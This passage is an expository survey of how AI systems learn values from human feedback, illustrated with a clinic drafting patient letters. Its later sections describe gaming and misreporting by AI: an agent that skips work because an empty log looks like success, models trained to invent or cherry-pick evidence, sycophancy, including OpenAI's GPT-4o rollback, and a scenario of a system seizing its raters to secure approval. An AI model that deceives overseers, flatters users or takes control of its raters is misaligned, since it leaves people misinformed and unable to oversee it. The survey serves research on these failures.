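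Better tools helped only partly. Sharma and colleagues built a version of a chatbot in which users could highlight a passage and comment on it, or answer the chatbot's questions until their complaint was specific. Twenty people did one writing task with this version and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With the new version, 91% of their feedback was specific about what to change, compared with 66% with ChatGPT, and 58% referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32%. The share that was clearly worded was 84.9%, compared with 77.6%. That difference was not statistically significant, though with so few participants the study cannot rule out a real improvement. Participants also said the new version took more mental effort, and they were about as satisfied with the results as they were with ChatGPT's.

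Ellis and Huang's experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in how people write, not in the limits of language. Besides choosing between lotteries, their participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw all 13 of a person's choices predicted their later ones 74% of the time, compared with 71% for an agent that had only their instructions. An agent with instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239.

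The three-point gap is an average, and 28% of participants did better with their written instructions than with their choices. Among people for whom one method worked better, only 56% picked that method, which is not significantly better than chance. Choices also work unusually well for lotteries, because lotteries involve only amounts of money and probabilities. A clinic's preferences about letters have many more dimensions, so two well-chosen comparisons would reveal much less about them.

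A clinic can collect more than one form of feedback. In Community Alignment, people explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. A doctor who picks the gentler draft and adds "she lives alone" gives the model both a choice and a clue to when it applies. However, a system that receives both needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Ellis and Huang gave agents a person's choices and her written instructions, and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. If a doctor wrote that letters should be blunt but kept choosing gentle ones, the tone of her patients' letters might depend on which company's model the clinic had bought.

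## What people reward without having said so

A doctor's choice between two drafts can convey that she values gentleness even though the clinic's instruction never mentions it. This follows from the arithmetic of comparisons, but it does not show that people often reward qualities nobody stated. Researchers have looked for such qualities by watching people judge outputs and by analysing large collections of ratings.

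### Criteria that appear during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who build products with language models decide what counted as a good output. GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Its prompt contained several rules, including one against extracting hashtags.

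The participants used a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria, which the user can edit or delete, and has the user mark outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, it writes several automatic tests and keeps the one that best matches the user's marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first insisted that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that most of it should be. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to work out whether dropping the symbol was enough.

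Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, a change in a person's criteria that comes from judging outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them find out what their criteria are. A doctor grading letters might start with accuracy and length. After ten letters, the doctor might add that none should open with the diagnosis, and after thirty, decide that this matters only for serious illnesses.

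One participant who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria reported finding rules that the prompt did not include. This is close to what the clinic hopes for, because judging outputs revealed requirements missing from a written specification. But the researchers had written the prompt, so some of the missing rules may have been ones that only this participant wanted.

The study also contains evidence that people need to see fewer outputs than this suggests. EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest criteria from the prompt, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that these matched what they wanted. One participant was put off at first by a list of seven, but after deleting some found that the rest covered everything. The suggestions helped participants much as the master list of objectives helped the business students.

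Someone still has to choose among the suggestions. Participants usually deleted some and added one or two criteria of their own. In a separate test, the researchers compared EvalGen, using criteria they had chosen themselves, with a fully automatic tool. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four tests together caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic tool's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected the same share of good outputs. For summaries of doctor-patient calls, the automatic tool added a test for neutral tone, which the researchers had not asked for.

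Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all their criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot establish that. It had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without seeing outputs, and the earlier research on objectives suggests that such a group would also have found some. The participants were also new to the task, so their criteria might have settled with practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that practice would have settled them, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. They point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they discover what mistakes students make.

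Drift makes it hard to tell whether a system is improving. If the average rating a doctor gives falls between May and August, the letters may have become worse or her standards may have risen. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. Participants in the study rated some research ideas a second time, alongside new ones, and the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated ideas from their ratings of the new ones. Suppose a doctor gives the same letter 70 in May and 60 in August, and gives a new letter 65 in August. By her May standards, the new letter would have scored about 75.

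### Omissions that show only in the result

People often notice a gap in their instructions when a system follows them. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), participants sketched who should be allowed to do what, and a system turned the sketches into formal rules. One participant forgot to include managers, so the system refused everything a manager tried to do. The participant called this "stupid, but it's fair" and saw at once what was missing. Some of the system's questions also led people to preferences they had not expressed before.

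Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, tried to measure how often this happens. Twelve people used a tool that builds small applications on request, such as a trip planner. The tool marked the places where it had decided something the user had not specified. A mark might offer another layout or prompt the user to confirm the weekly budget the tool had assumed. Participants later attributed 63% of 169 preferences to seeing the mark and the rest to something already on their minds. One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it".

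People may misremember whether they already had a wish or a mark prompted it, and a different set of marks would have produced a different percentage. But the participant who would have been satisfied illustrates a difficulty for the clinic, since a doctor may approve a letter only because she has not seen a better one.

Kim and colleagues also found eleven preferences that participants never expressed to the tool. One person thought some tabs should be merged but was "too lazy to edit that". In an earlier study, the team showed ten people finished applications and asked what they would change. The ten made 332 requests, although several said that a polished appearance normally discouraged them from thinking about changes. Fluent letters might have the same effect on doctors, in which case a clinic would learn more by showing them rough drafts or asking what they would change.

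### Five features that nobody asked about

People in these studies knew they were trying to work out what they wanted, but ratings can reveal qualities that people reward without noticing it or saying so. The best evidence comes from PRISM, one of the datasets in which responses differed mostly in style and tone.

PRISM recruited people from many countries in late 2023. Each person first used sliders to rate how important various qualities were in an AI system's responses, then held up to seven conversations with language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the person scored each answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards they rated the qualities of the answer they liked best, explained why they preferred it, and could write comments.

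In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 scores from 1,396 of these people. They focused on seven qualities from the survey: reflecting the person's values, creativity, good writing, factual information, multiple viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. For each, they devised a measure that a computer could calculate from the text. They also measured five features the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

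They then fitted a model of this form:

score = conversation effect + Σ βₖxₖ + model effect + position effect + error.

Here xₖ is the amount of feature k in an answer and βₖ is the number of points associated with it. The conversation effect limits the comparison to answers that the same person scored for the same message, so it does not matter that some people score more generously. The next two terms adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. For some of the features, the table gives the change in score associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each.

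| Feature of the answer | Quality in the survey | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest effect, although nobody had asked these people whether they wanted long answers. The model that wrote an answer and the place where the answer appeared together explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding the measures of the seven surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. So the features missing from the survey predicted scores at least as well as the measures of the qualities in it.

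The comparison somewhat favours length, because a computer can count words exactly but can only estimate most of the other qualities. For example, Chen and colleagues measured factual information by counting numbers and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual people found the answers. People did find longer answers more factual, so some of the reward for length may be a reward for information. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, length still raised the score, but by only 1.84 points. A preference for length also may not be a value.

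### What people's stated priorities did predict

If people know what they want, those who call a quality important should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each text measure vary with how important the person had said the corresponding quality was. On average, a standard deviation of extra importance added 0.09 points to the weight (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), which is too small to distinguish from zero. However, people who cared more about helpfulness seemed to reward relevance more.

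The link between people's stated priorities and their scores appeared when Chen and colleagues measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions rather than from the text, which suggests that people can say what they value. In an analysis that included both kinds of measure, extra importance added 0.85 points on average. People who said that creativity mattered gave relatively high scores to models that other people found creative. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with a different quality, so it was not simply that some models were better at everything.

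These opinions concern models rather than individual answers, and people gave them only about answers they had preferred. Opinions of the 21 models were also highly correlated across qualities. With those reservations, the result suggests that people's stated priorities were roughly accurate about the qualities as they perceived them, but gave little information about the features a computer could count. Similarly, a doctor who says she wants accurate letters may well reward letters her colleagues find accurate, but the clinic can't tell from her statement that she also prefers letters with headings.

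Chen and colleagues used simple rules to search participants' written comments and found that 7% had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Knowing how a person ranked the seven surveyed qualities added no detectable information about this weight. The researchers estimate that their search rules missed about four in five requests, so both percentages are too low. They also planned this part of the analysis only after they had begun.

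People could thus say something useful about length when they had answers to comment on. The survey could have asked about length directly, but its designers would have had to think of it first. The clinic's manager faces the same difficulty with gentleness.

### Why it is hard to learn one person's values this way

A preference that is obvious across 1,396 people can be hard to detect in any one of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17, both measured relative to how much each person's scores varied. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, and a model that gave everyone long answers would consistently displease them.

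Finding those people is difficult because the typical participant held only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so few conversations, even if people differ as much as the researchers estimate.

Information about the individual barely improved predictions. A model given no information about the person correctly predicted which of two answers that person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's written feedback from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 more correct predictions in 10,000. A better general model, also without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy.

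Two comparisons were enough to identify a blunt clinic in the earlier calculation, but those letters differed only in gentleness, and that fact was built into the model. PRISM's answers differed in many respects at once. A clinic that collects half a dozen ratings of ordinary drafts from each doctor will probably learn what the doctors have in common but little about how they differ. To learn what a particular doctor wants, it needs to collect many more of her ratings, show her drafts that differ in one respect at a time, or ask her directly.

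### Finding a value or making one

Participants in the EvalGen study who found a new rule while grading may have held it all along without being able to state it, or they may have formed it on the spot. Both explanations fit what Shankar and colleagues saw, but they imply different things about what feedback can achieve.

*The Tacit Dimension* (1966), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is the classic account of knowledge that people cannot put into words. Polanyi observed that we can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. He also described how the police helped witnesses convey such knowledge by having them pick the features that matched from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Together, the chosen pictures made a reasonable likeness.

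If gentleness is tacit in this sense, the nurse who recognises a cold letter but cannot define coldness is like the witness. As she sorts drafts, her choices gradually show what she knows, provided the drafts differ enough in gentleness.

In a possible example from the EvalGen study, all the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether if the tweet mentioned it only as #Nike, while another wanted Nike written without the symbol. Both got the same automatic test, which looked for the symbol and agreed with only one participant's marks. Shankar and colleagues attribute some such mismatches to tacit criteria. They add that this case could also count as criteria drift, since the participant who wanted Nike left out refined the criterion only after grading several outputs.

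The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* summarises his view as saying that people put a judgement together from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking of the options. One piece of evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher when asked for a number. If a doctor picks the gentle draft in a comparison but gives the blunt one a higher rating, neither answer is obviously the doctor's real preference.

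The same paper found possible examples in PRISM. One participant scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They distinguish this from having no opinion, which they think is why another participant scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Unlike the greeting scores, the scores for the neutral answer are still evidence of what the participant cares about, which is balance and directness.

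People may have values before anyone asks about them, even if their answers are inconsistent. A doctor may have been committed to both kindness and clarity for decades without deciding how much clarity she would give up for kindness. Asking her for feedback could then reveal that she cares about both and also lead her to decide how to balance them. Feedback in the clinic seems most likely to do both, since most doctors already care about kindness but few have had to compare several versions of the same letter.

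The distinction affects how the clinic should handle inconsistent feedback. If a doctor already has a definite view, her inconsistencies are errors, and collecting more judgements should bring the average closer to that view. If she forms her view as she judges the drafts, the average depends on which drafts she saw, their order, and how the clinic worded the question. Collecting more judgements in the same way would then measure her response to that procedure more precisely, and the clinic's choice of drafts would influence what she comes to prefer.

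### Conversations that prompt reflection

Some researchers deliberately help people form their values while collecting their feedback. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people to define respectful behaviour for an agent that picks apples on a small grid. Three other agents shared the grid, and each of the four agents owned an orchard.

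The system first showed a participant a few clips of the agent behaving in different ways, and asked whether each was respectful and why. A language model then guessed what the participant's judgements depended on and suggested other things to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the system, gives a simplified example. If a participant seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, the system might ask whether it also matters that the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. After the participant replied, the system asked about the clips it was least sure of. The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new clips.

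Its judgements matched the participant's own 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version that used examples and explanations but no reflective conversation scored 59%. In another study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the version with the conversation scored 65%, compared with 53% without it. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own decisions about the car did better than both, averaging 79%.

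Participants meant very different things by respect. They used 12 criteria between them, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. Many changed their definitions during the study, some because an example challenged their first idea and at least five because of the system's suggestions.

These changes make the improvement in accuracy hard to interpret. Participants labelled the test clips after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their labels better because the conversation drew out what they already thought or because it influenced what they thought. Blair and colleagues report that the method also did better for people whose opinions stayed fixed, which supports the first explanation for those people. A study could separate the two effects by collecting labels twice and having only half the participants hold the conversation in between.

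Influence is not necessarily a fault. A colleague who asks a doctor whether she has thought about patients who live alone is also influencing her, and she may be grateful. But if the system never mentions such patients, she may never think of them, and its designers will have unintentionally narrowed her values. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which draws lessons from a system that helps people describe the posts they want to see, recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people mark a preference as tentative or "not sure".

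### Revising rules and verdicts together

When neither general rules nor particular judgements are fixed in advance, philosophers have a method that John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes a person going back and forth between her principles and her judgements about cases, revising either to remove conflicts, until they fit together.

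Suppose a doctor believes that letters to patients should be gentle, but she approves a blunt third reminder to a patient on a dangerous drug. She could decide that her approval was a mistake or that her principle needs an exception for urgent warnings, and she will probably choose the exception. Next she rejects a letter because it names the patient's cancer directly. This time she might notice that she always tells patients the truth in person, and withdraw the rejection.

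*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a broader version that also includes background theories, which should have support independent of the moral views in question. For the clinic, these might include research on how well patients understand softened bad news. If the research showed that many patients do not realise they have to act, the doctor would have a reason to revise both her principle and her verdicts, even if she was comfortable with them.

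On this account, the value the clinic is looking for is what the doctor would still accept after comparing her judgements with her principles and the facts, so her feedback on a given day can be mistaken even if she had no settled view beforehand. This is a weaker standard than matching a view she already held, because two thoughtful doctors could reach different principles, and so might the same doctor if she had seen the letters in another order. What she accepts can also change when she meets a new kind of case.

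People may agree about cases before they agree about principles. For this reason, some proposals described in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) would guide AI systems with collections of agreed cases. Two doctors could both reject a letter as too cold, one because it might frighten the patient and the other because it might put her off coming back. The clinic could use their shared verdict straight away. It would need to choose between their reasons only when those reasons led to different verdicts on another letter.

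Such a process requires that people can change their minds. One participant in the EvalGen study twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. This made the marks look more consistent than the participant's views were. Several others realised they needed to change earlier marks, and were glad the tool let them. If a clinic trained a model on a doctor's first verdicts and never let her revise them, it would preserve verdicts she had since rejected.

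The two participants who relaxed their rule from all proper nouns to most of them may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable. They may also have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. One way to find out would be to show them an output that met the strict rule and ask whether they still thought the looser rule was good enough.

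## When the response misreports the value

A doctor may know what she wants from a letter and still approve one that falls short. Suppose the clinic expects its model to check every drug dose against the patient's record. The doctor sees only the finished letter, which reads the same whether the model checked the dose or guessed it correctly. If she approves a letter with a guessed dose, she rewards guessing, which she would never endorse.

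### What the judge cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a system learns from a judge in the doctor's position. The judge sees only an observation of what the system did, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the option that is better on average under that belief. An ordinary reward model treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each course of action looks to her, so a system that maximises its scores does whatever looks best to her.

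In one of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python on a user's computer and can now try to install an add-on called NumPy. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 5 points to the user and a failure −1. By default the installer reports only errors, so a success leaves nothing in the log. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation succeeded but shows the user so much text that a success is worth only 4 points. It can also skip NumPy, which also leaves nothing in the log.

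The user has to guess what an empty log means. A trusting user thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent installed NumPy, so an empty log looks worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points to her. A suspicious user puts the chance at 10%, so the same log looks worth 0.5 points to her.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to a trusting user | How it looks to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
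| Installs with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Default logging is best for both users, but neither user's feedback rewards it most. The trusting user's feedback trains the agent to skip the installation. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where a system looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. The suspicious user's feedback trains the agent to use detailed logging, so she gets 1.5 points instead of 2. They call this *overjustification*, where a system corrects the judge's low opinion of it but leaves her worse off. A doctoral student does the same if she spends a whole supervision meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss next steps.

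Adjusting the user's trust doesn't help. With these numbers, skipping looks best to a user who thinks an empty log means success more than 30% of the time, and detailed logging looks best to a less trusting user. An agent that always installed NumPy might earn the user's complete trust, which would make skipping look even better.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where each situation always produces the same observation. If a system looks best to the judge but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a system that is best but looks worse. The proof doesn't assume that the system intends to mislead anyone.

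A learner that knew what the judge believed on seeing each log could allow for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four cases where ordinary training failed, and the learner found the best behaviour in three, once by luck. But even a learner that knows the judge's beliefs exactly may be unable to determine the value from her feedback. Suppose a careful success and a careless one leave identical logs, and the judge thinks them equally likely. The log looks worth 5 to her whether the two successes are worth 6 and 4 or 10 and 0, so she makes the same choices either way. Real judges also hold different beliefs from one another, and nobody knows those beliefs exactly.

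It is simpler to let the judge see more, at least some of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest combining easy judgements based on partial observations with more laborious ones based on full observations. How many full inspections this takes depends on how the learner uses them. If the learner merely averaged the trusting user's verdicts, she would have to inspect about 58% of cases before installing NumPy looked better than skipping it. If she also gave −10 to every skipped installation she caught, 19% would be enough. Similarly, a doctor at the clinic could compare some letters with the patients' records and mark unchecked doses down heavily.

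### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

Inspection helps only if the judge correctly interprets what she sees. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the results. One group marked errors and another rated overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

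The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious text than in the models' ordinary output, partly because the cautious text was shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers found more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Asking about accuracy separately didn't solve the problem. When the researchers included responses that belonged to a different question, workers judged them less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. The researchers' checks were not independent of their hypothesis, but the result suggests that a clinic could ask doctors to score accuracy and tone separately and still get accuracy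 scores that partly measured tone.

People also reward agreement, which can encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues described pairs of responses by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. A model trained on people's preferences also rewarded truthfulness, so the two incentives conflict when a user is wrong.

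*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Models were trained to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more accurate. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, because the model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence.

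Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), attribute much of this to bugs. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied whole stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

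Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which a model can usually look for the right answer. It is stronger evidence that people short of time accept many well-argued mistakes. It is also an accidental example of Lang and colleagues' problem, since a reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds.

### Agreement in newer data and models

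Agreeing with a user is often right, for example when she says that antibiotics don't cure colds. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model rate both how valid each user's claim was and how much each response agreed with it. They did this for three sets of human judgements: HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, and votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

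| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in two of the datasets it is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena's voters, however, strongly preferred responses that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected its data matters. Voters on an open website may pick whatever pleases them, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of values, which may have made them more critical.

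Human feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented model families. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished models. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of them trained on live approval from users. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shapira and Benade, who found that whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons used for training.

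People don't seem to want unlimited flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used chatbots without knowing which model they were using or what instructions it had. They were slightly less willing to reuse a more sycophantic version than the ordinary one, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. The ordinary model may already have been about as flattering as they liked, so the result doesn't show that they disliked flattery itself.

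Sycophancy still varies widely between models. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them on claims that called for correction or qualification, the rate of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised that rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These results show that a model can become more sycophantic after training without any new feedback, but they don't estimate how often models flatter real users, because the users in the study were synthetic.

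### A warning that OpenAI overruled

Sometimes the people giving feedback notice a problem and the developer goes ahead anyway. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then described what it had known before the launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

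| Evidence | What it conveyed | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Whether someone liked a particular answer | Added them to the reward |
| Trials with a small number of users | That these users seemed to like the new model | Took them as a reason to launch |
| Expert testers' impressions | That something about the model felt slightly off | Launched anyway |
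| Automated tests | How well the model did on qualities OpenAI had chosen to test | Found good results, but had no launch test for sycophancy |

A developer can write a value into its specification and still train a model in a way that works against it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written policy on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. The main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, lost influence when OpenAI added new signals and made other changes.

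A user who gave a thumbs-up probably did like the answer, but her rating did not mean that she wanted a model that always answered like that, or that its advice would turn out well for her. The trials with users covered more than single answers, but they too measured what people liked. Only the expert testers reacted to the model's general manner, and their reactions were vague. Some worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

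Testers presumably also have misgivings about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often, so its decision not to listen to them is easier to criticize in hindsight. But a vague objection is at least a reason to investigate. OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations bothered them and written a test for what those conversations had in common. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

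The role of the thumbs ratings remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the ratings from the reward to see whether the flattery went away.

### Telling a value from a bias

Length, confidence, agreement and gentleness can all raise people's ratings. In the data, each is just a dimension with a positive weight, so a clinic that wants to keep gentleness and discard overconfidence needs something besides the ratings to tell which is the value.

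The same feature of a response can be both empathetic and sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that responses people considered empathetic also tended to strike them as sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how training can turn empathy into sycophancy. They asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction for the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

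They then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 values. On average it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. Still, a clinic that rewarded gentleness carelessly might get letters that let frightened patients believe they were well.

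An obvious test is to tell people what they have been rewarding and ask whether they stand by it. A doctor will probably want to stop if she learns that she favours letters that sound certain, but be pleased if she learns that she favours gentle ones. Her answer may depend, though, on whether the question calls the letters "supportive" or "flattering". People may also give the answer that sounds best. One reader of an online debate about rater errors thought that most people, if asked how much we should spend to save a child from leukaemia, would say there is no limit, though no health service could act on that. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased, so people may sincerely deny that flattery swayed them.

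The clinic could instead give the doctor better information and see whether her preference changes. Suppose she picks the more confident of two drafts 70% of the time, but only 50% once a fact-check shows that both are equally accurate. Then she valued accuracy and had been using confidence as a sign of it. If she still picks the confident draft 70% of the time, she may like confidence for its own sake, or she may not have read the fact-check.

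Information can also change what a value requires. A doctor who learns that many patients misunderstand softened letters may start choosing blunt ones without caring any less about gentleness. The test would then wrongly classify gentleness as a bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of valid and invalid claims is a similar test for a whole population. If people reward agreement only because they value truth, they should stop when the user is wrong. By that standard, the preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters looks more like a bias than the slight preference among Community Alignment's participants. But deciding whether a moral claim is invalid is itself a value judgement. The researchers reduce this problem by labelling claims based on faith or values separately, but their table still includes moral claims marked as invalid.

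People's explanations provide further evidence of what they value. If a doctor often picks gentle drafts and often mentions frightened patients, gentleness probably matters to her. But this evidence can be weak: when Movva and colleagues compared choices with written reasons, many of the matches were coincidental. Explanations would also miss a tacit value, because the doctor couldn't explain it, and they could make a bias look like a value, because someone swayed by a confident tone will honestly say that the letter seemed more accurate.

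Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they go wrong. Their result applies to all three tests, because answers, revised choices and explanations are behaviour too. Each test adds a normative assumption, such as that a doctor's informed choices show what she wants better than her hurried ones do. Most people would accept that assumption, and a preference that passes all three tests is probably safe to treat as a value. Many preferences will pass only some of them. The reward for length in PRISM, for instance, may partly be a reward for the information in longer answers. When the tests disagree, the clinic has to consider which mistake would be worse. Mistaking a taste for headings for a value does little harm, but the same mistake about a taste for confident-sounding doses could injure a patient.

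### If a system learned people's errors perfectly

A system that learns from feedback without making this distinction will learn people's errors along with their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this would be fatal in a powerful system. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, examines his argument. Yudkowsky says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings has to include those errors, and a more intelligent learner would only reproduce them more accurately. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would predict high ratings for the outcomes people wrongly rate highly, and if it then maximised the ratings perfectly, it would bring those outcomes about.

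Tyre asked why a small, predictable error should kill anyone, when it might only lose some value in a few places. Wentworth replied that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests ratings that are only slightly off. He said an approximation that was close everywhere would be fine, but he thinks people's ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and that a powerful system would seek those situations out. He also expects training to favour a system that pursues high ratings over one that pursues what the ratings stand for, because the first scores better whenever the two differ. Once such a system could act freely, it might lock the raters into mechanical suits that pressed the approval button for them.

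Tyre objected that developers would penalise anything like that during training, and that a system might learn early not to hurt people and keep that aim. Wentworth answered that a system that understood its training would distinguish attacking simulated people, which real raters would mark down, from seizing the real raters, after which it would get excellent ratings. Tyre came to find the argument plausible but still doubted that anyone could predict the behaviour of very advanced systems in such detail.

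Wentworth also pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim is conditional. It describes what follows if a system optimises hard for human ratings, but it doesn't show that training on ratings produces such a system. This matters for today's language models, which might learn ordinary concepts such as kindness in training without making ratings their goal.

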